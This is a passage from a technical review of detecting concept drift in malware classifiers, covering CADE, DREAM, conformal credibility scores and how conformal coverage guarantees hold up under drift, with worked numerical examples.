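| 10 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 153 of 160 |
| 15 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 140 of 155 |

CADE detected some members of 140 families with an encoder trained on only 15, which is good evidence that the learned distance generalizes to new malware. Transcend had an F1 of 0.76 in the same setting. But CADE's recall fell quickly as the number of known families grew, and 15 is few for a company that sees hundreds. Yang and colleagues could not test more known families because they needed enough samples of each (at least 298 here) to train an accurate classifier.

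### Finding the features that make a sample distant

An analyst who receives a flagged app also needs to know what is strange about it. CADE finds the nearest known class and uses the training sample closest to that class's centroid as a reference. It then searches for a small set of features whose replacement with the reference's values brings the flagged sample's embedding close to the centroid. It excludes features on which the two samples already agree. It gives each remaining feature a probability of replacement and adjusts these probabilities by gradient descent to minimise the remaining distance to the centroid plus a penalty on the number of replacements.

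Most other explanation methods search for changes that would carry a sample across a decision boundary. A drifting sample can be so far from the boundary that no small change does this, so the search can't tell which changes help. Distance still falls a little with each useful feature replacement. When the FakeDoc family was left out of training, CADE selected about 45 of more than 1,000 features per app, and replacing them cut the average distance from 5.4 to 0.07. The boundary method only reduced it to 4.0 with the same number of features. For Infiltration, a network attack that begins with a malicious email attachment, CADE's replacements cut the distance from 11.7 to 2.3, but only 1.4% of the altered samples came close enough to count as familiar.

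For one FakeDoc app, the nearest known family was GingerMaster. Many of the features CADE selected concerned reading, writing and sending text messages, and another was permission to disable the lock screen. These features fit published analyses of FakeDoc, which signs victims up to paid services by text message. They show how the app differs from GingerMaster, which is not always what makes it harmful. For an Infiltration sample, CADE's list included the timestamp, which shows only that the Infiltration attack and the known attack it was compared with took place at different times.

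### Where the distance misleads

CADE has trouble with families that have few training samples. Leaving out FakeInstaller, the largest of the eight Drebin families, moved the dividing date between training and test data to a time when GingerMaster and Plankton were still rare. Many later members of these two families looked nothing like the few early ones, so CADE flagged them. Finding every FakeInstaller app would have meant a precision of 82%. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is also unreliable for a small class, because it is a median of only a few numbers.

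A well-sampled family can cause the same error if it changes quickly. In the Blue Hexagon test with 15 known families, some new variants of known families lay further from their centroids than unseen families did. Yang and colleagues identify these variants as the main source of false positives. An analyst may well want to see them, because the classifier could misclassify them too. But the analyst cannot tell from distance alone whether a flagged sample belongs to a new family or is a new variant of a known one, and variants that the classifier still handles correctly take up places on the list.

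The opposite error occurs when a new family resembles an old one. *FARM* (2026), a system for classifying malware families, replaces CADE's contrastive loss with a triplet loss, which compares three samples at a time and requires only that a sample lie closer to a member of its own class than to a member of another. In tests on eight unseen families, results varied widely between families for all the methods, mainly because one family, vobfus, behaves much like two known families, fareit and zbot. A different loss does not help much if the features barely differ, but it may help when families are easier to tell apart. *Addressing malware family concept drift with triplet autoencoder* (2025) reports better overall results than CADE on Drebin, though the version that achieved them also replaced the MAD threshold with one from DBSCAN, a clustering method.

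All these methods need correct family labels. Yang and colleagues wanted to test CADE on Ember-2018, a public dataset of Windows malware, but found that one of its most common family labels, with 8,417 samples, was "high". Software had extracted the word from the antivirus verdict "Malicious (High Confidence)". A contrastive loss trained on that label would pull thousands of unrelated programs into one cluster, where samples from a new family could easily land.

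The ranked list can also be repetitive. If a new family produces hundreds of similar samples, they rank close together, and an analyst working from the top reviews them one after another. Yang and colleagues suggest clustering the flagged samples and inspecting a few from each cluster, but they did not test this.

### A detector trained apart from its classifier

CADE works independently of the classifier it monitors, so an operator can add it to any existing model without changing that model. But the two may rely on different features, in which case CADE can flag an app that the classifier would have labelled correctly, or miss one that the classifier mislabels. A mislabelled app can even lie close to the centre of a cluster, where the distance score is lowest.

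In one test, *DREAM* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2024) measured how well four drift scores separated a classifier's errors from its correct predictions. The classifier labelled Android apps as malicious or benign, and the data comprised 4,410 malicious and 43,641 benign apps from 2015 to 2020. Averaged over the years from 2016 to 2020, the AUROC was 0.645 for CADE, 0.647 for the softmax probability, 0.660 for Transcendent and 0.667 for a version of HCC's score adapted to work with any classifier. Guessing would give 0.5, so none of them did well, and the averages are too close together to count much against CADE in particular. By year, CADE was the best of the four in 2017 and 2018, with 0.739 in 2018, but it fell to 0.487 in 2020, which is no better than chance. This suggests that the detector needs retraining just as the classifier does.

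Their comparison across three classifiers is more relevant to the criticism. The task was again to find members of a family left out of training, in Drebin and in a newer dataset, MalRadar. CADE matched DREAM when the classifier was a simple network on Drebin features, the setting in which Yang and colleagues had tested it on Android apps. The other two classifiers were MaMaDroid, which models the order in which an app calls system functions, and DAMD, a convolutional network that reads the app's raw instructions. With these more complex inputs, CADE's performance dropped by as much as 26.5%.

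DREAM keeps the contrastive autoencoder but brings the classifier into both the training and the score. It passes an app through the autoencoder, runs the classifier on the original and on the rebuilt version, and compares the two outputs. If the classifier gives class i a probability of p_i for the original and q_i for the rebuilt version, the "concept reliability loss" is

−Σ p_i · log(q_i)

Suppose the classifier gives the original app probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The loss is 0.33 if it gives the rebuilt version the same probabilities, and 1.12 if it gives the rebuilt version 0.3 and 0.7. The idea is that the autoencoder can rebuild familiar apps without losing the information the classifier relies on, but garbles unfamiliar ones. The drift score is a weighted sum of this loss and the classifier's ordinary uncertainty about the original. Computing it requires only the classifier and the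 autoencoder, not stored training data or centroids.

Part of DREAM's embedding also represents named behaviours, such as stealing information or controlling the phone remotely. The researchers took behaviour labels for each family from threat reports and trained the encoder to predict them.

On Drebin, averaged over the three classifiers, DREAM's AUROC for unseen families was 15.6% higher than CADE's, 12.0% higher than Transcendent's and 12.4% higher than that of the softmax probability. On MalRadar the gains were 8.3%, 11.0% and 14.7%, respectively. In the test on classification errors, DREAM's average AUROC was 0.791, compared with 0.667 for the best existing method and 0.731 for a version of HCC's score that He and colleagues had improved, and it was still 0.763 in 2020. These results are good evidence that a drift score should take account of the classifier, but doing so brings back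 some of the weakness of softmax uncertainty. If the classifier confidently labels both a new trojan and its rebuilt version benign, both parts of DREAM's score are low.

DREAM also changes the retraining step. Analysts correct an app's predicted behaviours as well as its family name, and the classifier and detector then train together. With the simple classifier on Drebin and 20 labelled apps, DREAM reached an F1 of 0.93, compared with 0.53 for ordinary retraining. With 100 labels, the scores were 0.98 and 0.92. Ordinary retraining may have scored low with few labels partly because the researchers replaced the classifier's output layer with a randomly initialised one to make room for the new family. DREAM's advantage was much smaller in other settings. For MaMaDroid on MalRadar with 100 labels, F1 was 0.84 with DREAM and 0.82 without.

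A DREAM label also contains more information than an ordinary one, and it would usually take more work to produce. In the experiments, the behaviours came from existing reports and applied to a whole family at once. For a family that nobody has described yet, an analyst would first have to work out what the malware does.

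## How do conformal credibility scores decide which predictions to reject?

Conformal evaluation needs only a score that an existing classifier can supply, whereas CADE and DREAM both need a trained encoder. The method compares a new input's score with the scores of known examples of the predicted class. If too few of those examples are as unusual as the new input, the operator rejects the prediction. *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to malware classifiers to detect ageing before accuracy falls. Barbero and colleagues later developed it into Transcendent, which can handle much larger datasets.

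### From a raw score to credibility

The method starts from a nonconformity measure, a function that says how unlike a set of reference examples a given input is. A larger score means a stranger input. Barbero and colleagues suggest measures for several kinds of classifier:

| Classifier | Possible nonconformity measure |
|---|---|
| Nearest centroid | Distance from the centre of the class |
| Linear, such as Drebin | Minus the distance from the decision boundary |
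| Nearest neighbours | Share of the neighbours that belong to another class |
| Random forest | Share of the decision trees that vote for another class |
| Neural network | Minus the probability of the class |

The minus signs give a low score to an app that is far from the boundary or has a high probability, because such an app is a clear member of its class.

Such scores have no common scale. A distance of 2.0 may be ordinary in one class and extreme in another, so conformal evaluation converts the score into a p-value for each class:

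p = (number of the class's reference examples that score at least as high as the new input) / (number of the class's reference examples)

Suppose the measure is distance from the centre of the class, and the operator has ten malicious and ten benign reference apps. The classifier labels a new app malicious. The new app's distance from the centre of the malicious class is 2.0, and only one of the ten malicious apps is at least that far out, so its p-value for the malicious class is 1/10, or 0.1. Six of the ten benign apps are at least as far from the benign centre as the new app is, so its p-value for the benign class is 0.6.

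Credibility is the p-value of the predicted class, here 0.1. Conformal confidence, which despite its name is unrelated to the probability the classifier outputs, is one minus the highest p-value among the other classes, here 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Unlike softmax probabilities, p-values do not have to sum to one, so they can all be low, which means the input fits none of the known classes.

Jordaney (2019), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats*, interprets the four combinations of high and low values. The p-values below are invented, for an app that the classifier calls malicious:

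| Malicious p-value | Benign p-value | Credibility | Conformal confidence | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.02 | High | High (0.98) | The app fits the predicted class and no other |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | Low | High (0.98) | The app fits neither class, as with a new family |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | Low | Low (0.40) | The app fits the other class better |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | High | Low (0.40) | The app fits both classes |

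The third combination can arise when the measure is separate from the classifier, as in the example. It should be rare if the measure comes from the classifier's own score, because an app on the malicious side of the boundary would then fit the benign class poorly.

When new malware resembles the reference malware, its credibility scores, which are p-values, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because some members of any class are more typical than others. Correct predictions therefore normally have an average credibility of about 0.5, and a threshold of 0.1 rejects about a tenth of ordinary malware. A credibility score is not the probability that the prediction is right. When Jordaney applied the method to Drebin without drift, correct predictions had an average credibility of about 0.5 and errors had less than 0.2. Average conformal confidence was above 0.9 for both, so it hardly helped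 to distinguish them.

### Judging a label or choosing one

Conformal evaluation borrows its p-values from conformal prediction, an older method that outputs a set of labels. The operator picks an error level, say 5%, and the set contains every label whose p-value is above 0.05. For the app in the worked example, the set is {malicious, benign} at an error level of 5%, {benign} at 20%, and empty at 70%. At the 5% level, the set is guaranteed to contain the true label at least 95% of the time, provided that new inputs follow the same distribution as the reference examples.

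A conformal predictor that has to give a single label chooses the one with the highest p-value, which is "benign" here. A conformal evaluator keeps the classifier's label, "malicious", and reports a credibility of only 0.1. The two methods also define credibility and confidence slightly differently. In conformal prediction, credibility is the highest p-value (0.6 here) and confidence is one minus the second highest (0.9). The definitions agree whenever the classifier chooses the label with the highest p-value.

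Barbero and colleagues explain that low credibility suggests drift because it conflicts with conformal prediction's assumption that every input belongs to a known class. If even the best-fitting class has a p-value of 0.01, the prediction set is empty at every error level above 1%. An empty set cannot contain the true label, so the assumption has probably failed for this input.

They also tested CP-Reject, an earlier method that uses conformal prediction both to choose labels and to decide which to withhold. On their Android data, its F1 was about the same for the predictions it kept as for those it rejected, so the rejections were of little use. But CP-Reject used a different classifier and nonconformity measure, so the result does not isolate the effect of separating the evaluator from the prediction.

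### Where the reference scores come from

The reference scores should come from a classifier that was not trained on the reference examples. Classifiers tend to fit their training data closely, so those examples would look more typical than they are, and new inputs would look strange in comparison. Four kinds of conformal evaluator deal with this in different ways.

The transductive evaluator, used in the original Transcend, removes one app from the training set, trains the classifier on the rest and computes the p-value of the removed app. It repeats this for every app. This uses all the data, but a training set of 50,000 apps requires training 50,000 classifiers, plus a final one on the full set for deployment.

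The approximate transductive evaluator removes apps from the training data in batches. It splits the data at random into k equal folds and trains k classifiers, each on all but one fold. It then pools the p-values from all the folds and trains a final classifier on all the data. This works if removing a whole fold changes the decision boundary about as little as removing one app would. That assumption is safer for linear classifiers than for models that change a lot when their training data changes slightly.

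The inductive evaluator splits the data once, trains a single classifier on one part, and uses the other part, the calibration set, only to compute reference scores. It needs the least computation of the four evaluators, but the classifier has less data to learn from, and the result depends on how representative the calibration set is.

The cross-conformal evaluator repeats the inductive procedure k times, with each fold serving once as the calibration set, and keeps all k classifiers. Each classifier tests a new app against its own calibration set, and the evaluator accepts the prediction if more than half of the classifiers accept it. An operator can change the number of votes required at any time without recalibrating. With ten folds, Barbero and colleagues found that requiring more votes led to more rejections, including more needless ones, and that the evaluator eventually rejected every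 app when the vote had to be unanimous.

They also measured the processing time for calibration on their Android data, where training the classifier once took about ten minutes:

| Evaluator | Classifiers trained | Processor time |
|---|---|---|
| Transductive | One per training app, plus one | 1.9 years (estimate) |
| Approximate transductive | k + 1 (here 11) | 46 hours |
| Inductive | 1 | 11.5 hours |
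| Cross-conformal | k (here 10) | About 36 hours |

The ten parts of the cross-conformal calculation can run in parallel, so with enough processors it finishes as quickly as the inductive one. It needs more memory because all ten classifiers stay in use.

The methods that need less computation seem to lose little performance. On a sample of Windows programs small enough for the full transductive method, the average F1 of the kept predictions was 0.97 for both transductive versions, 0.94 for the inductive evaluator and 1.00 for the cross-conformal one. However, the classifier behind the inductive evaluator had an F1 of only 0.45 without rejection, compared with about 0.7 for the others, because its small training set had been reduced further.

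The reference examples also have to represent the class well. DroidEvolver, an Android detector that updates itself, uses a score much like credibility but compares each new app with a small buffer of past apps. In the same study, DroidEvolver rejected more correct predictions than it kept, and Barbero and colleagues suspect that the buffer was too small to be representative.

### Setting the thresholds

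An operator must choose a credibility threshold below which predictions are rejected. Transcend and Transcendent use a separate threshold for each predicted class, because the scores of malicious and benign apps are distributed differently. They choose the thresholds on calibration data, where the true labels show which predictions are wrong. A simple option is to set each threshold at the first quartile of the credibility of correct predictions, which by definition rejects a quarter of them.

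A more careful approach treats the choice of which predictions to reject as an optimisation problem, where the operator maximises one quantity while limiting another. In most of their experiments, Barbero and colleagues maximised the F1 of the kept predictions while rejecting less than 15% of the total. Without that limit, keeping only a handful of very easy apps would give the highest F1.

The original Transcend tried every combination of thresholds on a grid. With 100 possible values per class, two classes have 10,000 combinations, but ten malware families have 10^20. Transcendent draws combinations at random and keeps the best one, stopping after a fixed number of attempts or a long run without improvement.

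To compare the two searches, the researchers trained a classifier on one month of Android apps and tested it on the next 59. Without rejection, it made 23,015 errors. A grid search over 1.3 million threshold combinations left 2,187 errors among the kept predictions, and a random search with 10,000 attempts left 3,259. Both had an F1 of 0.99, and the researchers consider them equivalent, but the random search left about 50% more errors with less than a hundredth as many attempts.

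Any limit the operator sets holds on the calibration data but gradually fails as drift accumulates, as the 15% limit on rejections did. When Barbero and colleagues instead minimised rejections subject to an F1 of at least 0.8, the rejection rate stayed below 10%, but F1 began near 0.8 and declined. They advise operators to decide first how many rejected inputs they can process and how long the classifier will run before retraining.

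Yumlembam and colleagues object that a fixed limit on rejections is arbitrary, since the right number depends on how many predictions are wrong. They choose the threshold that maximises the harmonic mean of the percentage of correct predictions accepted and the percentage of errors rejected. A threshold that accepts 90% of correct predictions and rejects 50% of errors scores 64, while one that achieves 75% on both scores 75. This prevents either percentage from becoming very low, but it ignores the workload for analysts, who review the rejected files. Correct predictions usually far outnumber errors, so rejecting a larger share of them adds many files to review. In 10,000 predictions with 100 errors, the second threshold would reject 2,475 correct predictions instead of 990, and catch only 25 more errors.

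### Transcend on Drebin, Marvin and a missing Windows family

The main Transcend experiment used the two Android collections that Yang and colleagues later used to test retraining with CADE. Jordaney trained the Drebin classifier on the Drebin dataset and tested it on 4,500 benign and 4,500 malicious apps from Marvin, which extends to 2014, two years later than Drebin. The nonconformity measure used distance from the decision boundary. The thresholds had to give an F1 of at least 0.99 on the calibration data while keeping at least 76% of predictions.

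| | All predictions | Kept | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware flagged | 1,610 | 1,610 | 0 |
| Malware missed | 2,890 | 504 | 2,386 |
| Benign apps passed | 4,498 | 4,257 | 241 |
| Benign apps flagged | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The evaluator rejected 29% of the predictions, and 91% of those were errors. Recall rose from 0.36 across all predictions to 0.76 among those it kept, but the classifier still labelled 504 malicious apps as benign with high enough credibility to avoid rejection.

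Jordaney also compared credibility with the classifier's own probability, setting each threshold at the first quartile of the values for correctly classified samples. The probability threshold did much worse, keeping only 12% of the malware, and the classifier had correctly detected 32% of the malware this threshold rejected. The credibility threshold kept 40% of the malware and rejected no correct detections. The comparison is hard to interpret because the two thresholds rejected such different amounts of malware. With thresholds at the median, most of the difference disappeared. Recall among the kept predictions was 0.87 for credibility and 0.81 for probability, and among the rejected ones it was 0.31 and 0.33.

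The second experiment simulated a new family by training the classifier on seven families of Windows malware from a public Microsoft dataset and testing it on an eighth, Tracur. The classifier assigned 358 of 509 Tracur samples to a family called Vundo and 140 to one called Kelihos_ver1, some with probabilities above 0.5. The Tracur samples' p-values were close to zero for every family.

The nonconformity measure here was the classifier's probability with a minus sign, so both results came from the same numbers. The p-value adds a comparison with the rest of the class. If 99% of real Vundo samples have a probability above 0.95, a sample with a probability of 0.7 has a credibility of at most 0.01, even though 0.7 may look adequate on its own.

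Barbero and colleagues criticise the Android experiment for creating drift by joining two separately collected datasets. They measured how much the distribution of malware features changed between training and test data, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. They found a divergence of 697 between Drebin and Marvin, the two joined datasets, but an average of 190 between the training and test periods of their own dataset. So drifting apps were probably easier to recognise in the original experiment than they would be in practice.

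### Transcendent over four years of Android apps

Transcendent trained and calibrated Drebin on apps from 2014, then tested it without retraining on each month's apps from 2015 to 2018. All the apps came from a single archive. The table shows F1 as area under time (AUT), which is roughly the monthly average.

| | Approximate transductive | Inductive | Cross-conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
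| Kept, by credibility | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Kept, by credibility and conformal confidence | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Kept, by probability | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Rejected, by credibility | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Rejected, by probability | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

With the approximate transductive and inductive evaluators, the F1 of the kept predictions stayed above 0.8 for two years. Without rejection, the classifier became worse than random guessing within a year. Adding a threshold on conformal confidence helped the inductive evaluator a great deal and barely changed the other two evaluators, but it also doubles the number of thresholds to search for.

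The F1 scores of 0 in the table show only that the classifier correctly detected no malware among the rejected apps, because F1 doesn't count benign apps correctly labelled as benign. Barbero and colleagues go further and conclude that the classifier would have misclassified every rejected app. But it rejected about 26 apps a day, or about 38,000 over the four years, and the dataset contains only 26,387 malicious apps. At least about 12,000 of the rejected apps must therefore have been benign, and the classifier had probably labelled most of those correctly.

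In the Transcend data, the first-quartile credibility threshold rejected no correct detections, but it also rejected 35% of the benign apps in the test, all of which the classifier had correctly classified as benign. Analysts would have received about 1,580 harmless apps along with 2,720 malicious ones that the classifier had missed.

The researchers repeated the test with an inductive evaluator in two other fields. One dataset contained Windows programs from 2017, classified by boosted decision trees. When unfamiliar malware surged in the sixth month, the evaluator rejected more predictions without accepting more errors, while probability thresholds performed poorly. The other dataset contained PDF files from five weeks in 2012, with little drift. Probability thresholds worked much better there, but credibility still did best, raising the F1 of the kept predictions to 1.0.

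### Does credibility improve on the score behind it?

The large gap between credibility and probability in the Transcendent table is puzzling, because the two should rank apps in almost the same order. Within one predicted class, the p-value never rises as the nonconformity score rises. If the score is minus the probability, a credibility threshold therefore has the same effect as some probability threshold. For example, if 10% of malicious calibration apps have a probability below 0.83, rejecting malicious predictions with a credibility below about 0.1 means rejecting those with a probability below about 0.83.

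Drebin's score is a distance from the boundary, but Jordaney notes that the usual conversion from such a score to a probability also preserves the order. So the gap probably arose because the search put the thresholds in better places or the fitted classifiers differed, not because credibility identified different apps as suspect. Even without rejection, the AUT in the probability runs was 0.02 to 0.04 lower. When He and colleagues compared whole rankings, Transcendent and softmax probability were nearly equal, which also supports this explanation.

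Results without drift also suggest that the conformal step does not improve rejection by itself. Yumlembam and colleagues tested an inductive evaluator and a plain threshold on the same Windows detector, using the same calibrated probability. On EMBER, a large collection of Windows programs, the evaluator accepted about 7,700 fewer correct predictions and 10 more errors than the plain threshold, so it was slightly worse on both counts.

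On the UCSB dataset the difference was much larger. UCSB consists mainly of packed programs, whose code is compressed or encrypted so that a scanner cannot easily read it. One detector, which combined decision trees with a single network, was trained and tested on UCSB itself. A plain threshold accepted 53,081 of its correct predictions and 103 of its errors, while the conformal evaluator accepted 36,916 correct predictions and 167 errors. The evaluator rejected more than half of the malware that the detector had correctly flagged.

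### Blind spots in the nonconformity measure

Since credibility preserves the order of the scores, a nonconformity measure built from a classifier's output misses the errors that the classifier makes with high confidence. Suppose a new trojan falls far on the benign side of Drebin's boundary, and 950 of 1,000 benign calibration apps lie closer to the boundary. The trojan's credibility is 0.95, so the evaluator accepts it as a typical benign app. An ordinary benign app near the boundary may have a credibility of 0.05 and go to an analyst.

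Credibility depends heavily on the choice of measure, as the earlier example of the closed-world problem shows. The app from an unknown family had the same softmax probability as a typical member of family A, but a much lower raw score for A. The two apps therefore have the same credibility if the measure is minus the probability, but the unknown app has lower credibility if the measure is minus the raw score.

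The strong results on the Transcendent data don't rule out such blind spots. They suggest that most of the malware Drebin missed in those years had moved only slightly past the boundary, where a measure based on distance from it can detect them. An operator cannot assume that the next malware family will also stay close to the boundary.

Yumlembam and colleagues tried to improve the nonconformity measure by using the uncertainty of an ensemble of ten neural networks. They trained a detector on EMBER and tested it on UCSB. Its accuracy fell from 99.5% on EMBER to 72% on UCSB. The inductive evaluator accepted 22.8% of the wrong predictions when it used the detector's probability as the measure, and 16% when it used ensemble uncertainty. The share of correct predictions accepted with ensemble uncertainty remained competitive. If 280 out of 1,000 packed programs are misclassified, using ensemble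 uncertainty reduces the undetected errors from about 64 to 45.

Both versions chose their thresholds by the same rule, so we can credit the improvement to the measure. The most effective measures were the average entropy of the networks' outputs and the entropy of their average output.

This experiment did not test change over time, since EMBER covers 2017 and 2018 and most of the UCSB programs date from January 2017 to March 2018. The two datasets differ mainly because UCSB concentrates on packed software. On BODMAS, a collection of Windows programs from 2019 and 2020, the detector trained on EMBER was still 99.2% accurate, so there was hardly any drift for a better measure to detect.

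Operators can check a candidate measure before deployment with what Jordaney calls an alpha assessment. They compute p-values for calibration examples and plot those of correct and incorrect predictions separately. If the two groups overlap heavily, no threshold will separate them and the measure is unsuitable. The assessment can rule out a poor measure, but it uses only past examples, so a measure that separates old errors perfectly can still give high credibility to a future trojan that scores like a benign app.

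Despite these limits, the method works with almost any classifier. It doesn't need malware to be grouped into families or the classifier to learn differently, although the inductive version leaves the classifier less training data. The classifier doesn't have to output probabilities either. Jordaney applied the method to BotFinder, which identifies families of botnet malware from their network traffic and outputs only its own matching score. Conformal evaluation is therefore practical for an operator who has a working detector and wants a consistent way to set thresholds for each class.

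The same flexibility lets an operator replace a weak measure with a better one. Barbero and colleagues suggest combining Transcend with CADE, whose learned distance could serve as the nonconformity measure. A new trojan far from every known cluster would then have low credibility even if the classifier labeled it benign with high confidence. But the operator would again need to train an encoder, which requires correct family labels.

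## Does the conformal guarantee survive drift?

The coverage guarantee of conformal prediction holds for any classifier and any nonconformity measure, even a poor one. But it requires new inputs to come from the same source as the reference examples, and drift breaks that condition.

### The guarantee and its proof

Split conformal prediction, the simplest version, has four steps:

1. Train the classifier on part of the data and set aside n other labelled examples for calibration.
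2. Compute the nonconformity score s(x, y) of each calibration example with its true label.
3. Choose an error level α, such as 0.1. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff q.
4. For a new input x, include every label y for which s(x, y) ≤ q.

The guarantee is

P(the set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give a short proof of the coverage guarantee based on ranks. With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the cutoff is the 90th lowest score. The new input's score, computed with its true label, brings the total to 100 scores. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the lowest 90 with probability 90/100. When it is, it does not exceed the cutoff, so the prediction set contains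 the true label. In general, with n calibration examples and no ties, coverage is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The step "equally likely to be in any position" requires exchangeability, and the rest of the proof is counting. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) calls a sequence exchangeable if all its orderings are equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool.

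Randomly splitting a dataset makes the calibration and test examples exchangeable, so a test on such a split will show the promised coverage. That coverage is not guaranteed in deployment or when testing in time order, as TESSERACT requires, because later examples may not be exchangeable with the calibration examples.

### How much coverage drift removes

Suppose the 99 calibration scores are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 9.9. For 90% coverage the cutoff is 9.0. Without drift, new scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and 90% of them fall below the cutoff. Now suppose that drift raises every new score by the same amount while the operator keeps the old cutoff:

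| Increase in scores | Range of new scores | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 | 90% |
| 1 | 1 to 11 | 80% |
| 3 | 3 to 13 | 60% |
| 6 | 6 to 16 | 30% |

More calibration examples from the old period would not help, because they would only make the estimate of the outdated cutoff more precise. Drift can also lower the scores, which makes the sets larger than necessary. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) points out that, without further assumptions, an operator cannot tell in advance whether drift will raise or lower the scores.

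Tibshirani and colleagues measured the loss of coverage on data about the noise that aircraft wing sections make, where the prediction is a range of values instead of a set of labels. With a 90% target, average coverage was 90.2% on ordinary test data but fell to 82.2% when they resampled the test data to make some operating conditions more common.

A new malware family is worse for a classifier that predicts families, because the true label is not among its classes. Coverage for that family is therefore zero at any cutoff.

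### Coverage within each class

Even without drift, the guarantee applies only to the average over all inputs, so it can hold while the detector fails on most malicious apps. If 90% of apps are benign, and the prediction sets contain the true label for 98% of benign apps but only 18% of malicious ones, total coverage is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 18% = 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee.

Class-by-class calibration, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, prevents this by using a separate cutoff q_y for each class y, computed only from that class's n_y calibration examples. The set contains every label for which s(x, y) ≤ q_y. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) states the resulting guarantee for two classes:

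P(the set contains y, given that the true label is y) ≥ 1 − α, for each class y

The class-conditional conformal guarantee requires exchangeability only within each class. It therefore holds if malware only becomes more or less common (pure label shift), but not if the malicious apps themselves change.

The drawback is that each class needs enough examples of its own. With α = 0.1 and eight examples, the cutoff is the sorted score at position 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, rounded up to 9. Only eight scores exist, so the cutoff is infinite and every set contains that label. A finite cutoff requires at least nine examples at 90% coverage and 99 at 99%. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) identifies this as the main difficulty, because scarce classes get coverage only through uninformative sets. This affects many malware families, which have only a handful of known members.

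The guarantee also concerns an app's true class, but an operator sees only the predicted class. Covering 90% of malicious apps does not limit the share of malware among the apps that the classifier passes as benign, because that share also depends on how common malware is.

### What low credibility means

Angelopoulos and colleagues define the p-value behind credibility slightly differently from Transcend, counting the new input among the examples:

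p = (1 + number of reference examples that score at least as high as the new input) / (n + 1)

With this correction, and if there is no drift, the true label's p-value is 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time. Without the added 1s, the formula can give an ordinary input a p-value of exactly zero, but the difference is negligible with thousands of reference examples.

When nothing has changed, credibility is spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so about 100 of every 1,000 apps classified as malicious should have a credibility below 0.1. If 250 do, the new apps almost certainly differ from the reference apps.

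A single low value is much weaker evidence. Barbero and colleagues interpret low credibility as a high probability that the app is drifting, but a p-value only measures how often a familiar app would look at least this strange. The probability of drift also depends on how many apps are drifting. Suppose that every drifting app has a credibility below 0.05, as do 5% of familiar apps:

| Drifting apps per 1,000 | Familiar apps below 0.05 | Share of low-credibility apps that are drifting |
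|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49 | 29% |
| 200 | 40 | 83% |

An app with a credibility of 0.03 is probably familiar in the first month and probably drifting in the second. The prediction for a drifting app may still be right, since a detector can correctly flag an unfamiliar family as malicious. The coverage guarantee also does not limit the error rate among the predictions an operator keeps, because it applies to whether a set of labels contains the true one, while Transcend's thresholds select single predictions.

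### Conformal martingales

In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) use the accumulation of low p-values as a running test of exchangeability. They compute each p-value by comparing the new input with all earlier ones, breaking ties at random. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and evenly distributed between 0 and 1, so nobody can make money on average by betting on them.

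The test is an imaginary gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each p-value by

1 + ε(p − 0.5)

Setting ε to −1 is a bet on low p-values, and setting it to 1 is a bet on high ones. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the capital by 1.45, and one of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. If the p-values are evenly distributed, the average factor is 1. The capital's expected next value then equals its present value, which makes it a martingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c, so an alarm set at 100 has at most a 1% chance of going off falsely, however long the test runs. With ε = −1, thirteen p-values of 0.05 in a row would set it off.

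Vovk and colleagues divide the capital between a bet on low values, a bet on high values and no bet, and redistribute 1% of it evenly at each step so the gambler can switch bets. They trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then switched to red ones. The median delay before the alarm was 55 red wines for a neural network with its signed prediction error as the score, and 720 for a support vector model with the absolute error.

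A score based only on a wine's distance from the nearest training example, without the quality ratings, needed just 29. This is encouraging for malware detection, where true labels arrive late. However, unlike a test based on prediction errors, a test based on this score also reacts to changes that do not affect accuracy. The switch from white to red was also sudden and complete, and gradual drift would take longer to detect.

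A martingale's capital tends to shrink while the data are stable, so after a year without drift it needs a long time to recover once drift begins. The CUSUM procedure addresses this by raising an alarm when the capital has grown c-fold since any earlier point, not just since the start. This limits the rate of false alarms, but no longer keeps the total probability of one small. The evidence can also fade after a change, because the new inputs join the comparison group and start to look normal. As with the stream tests described earlier, an operator can use a martingale to decide when to retrain, but not which apps to reject.

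### Reweighting the old examples

Tibshirani and colleagues restore coverage when the drift is purely covariate shift, so that only the mix of inputs changes. They weight each calibration example by the likelihood ratio w(x), which is how much more common inputs like x are in the new data than in the old. For a new input x, calibration example i has the weight

p_i = w(x_i) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x))

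The new input's own share, w(x) divided by the same total, is placed at a score of infinity. The cutoff is the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α. If inputs like the new one were very rare before, its share can exceed α, in which case the cutoff is infinite and the set contains every label.

In the wing-section test, the true weights raised coverage from 82.2% to 90.8%. But results varied more between trials, because a few examples carried most of the weight. A common estimate of the effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw². If 90 calibration apps have a weight of 0.1 and ten have a weight of 5, the effective sample size is only about 14.

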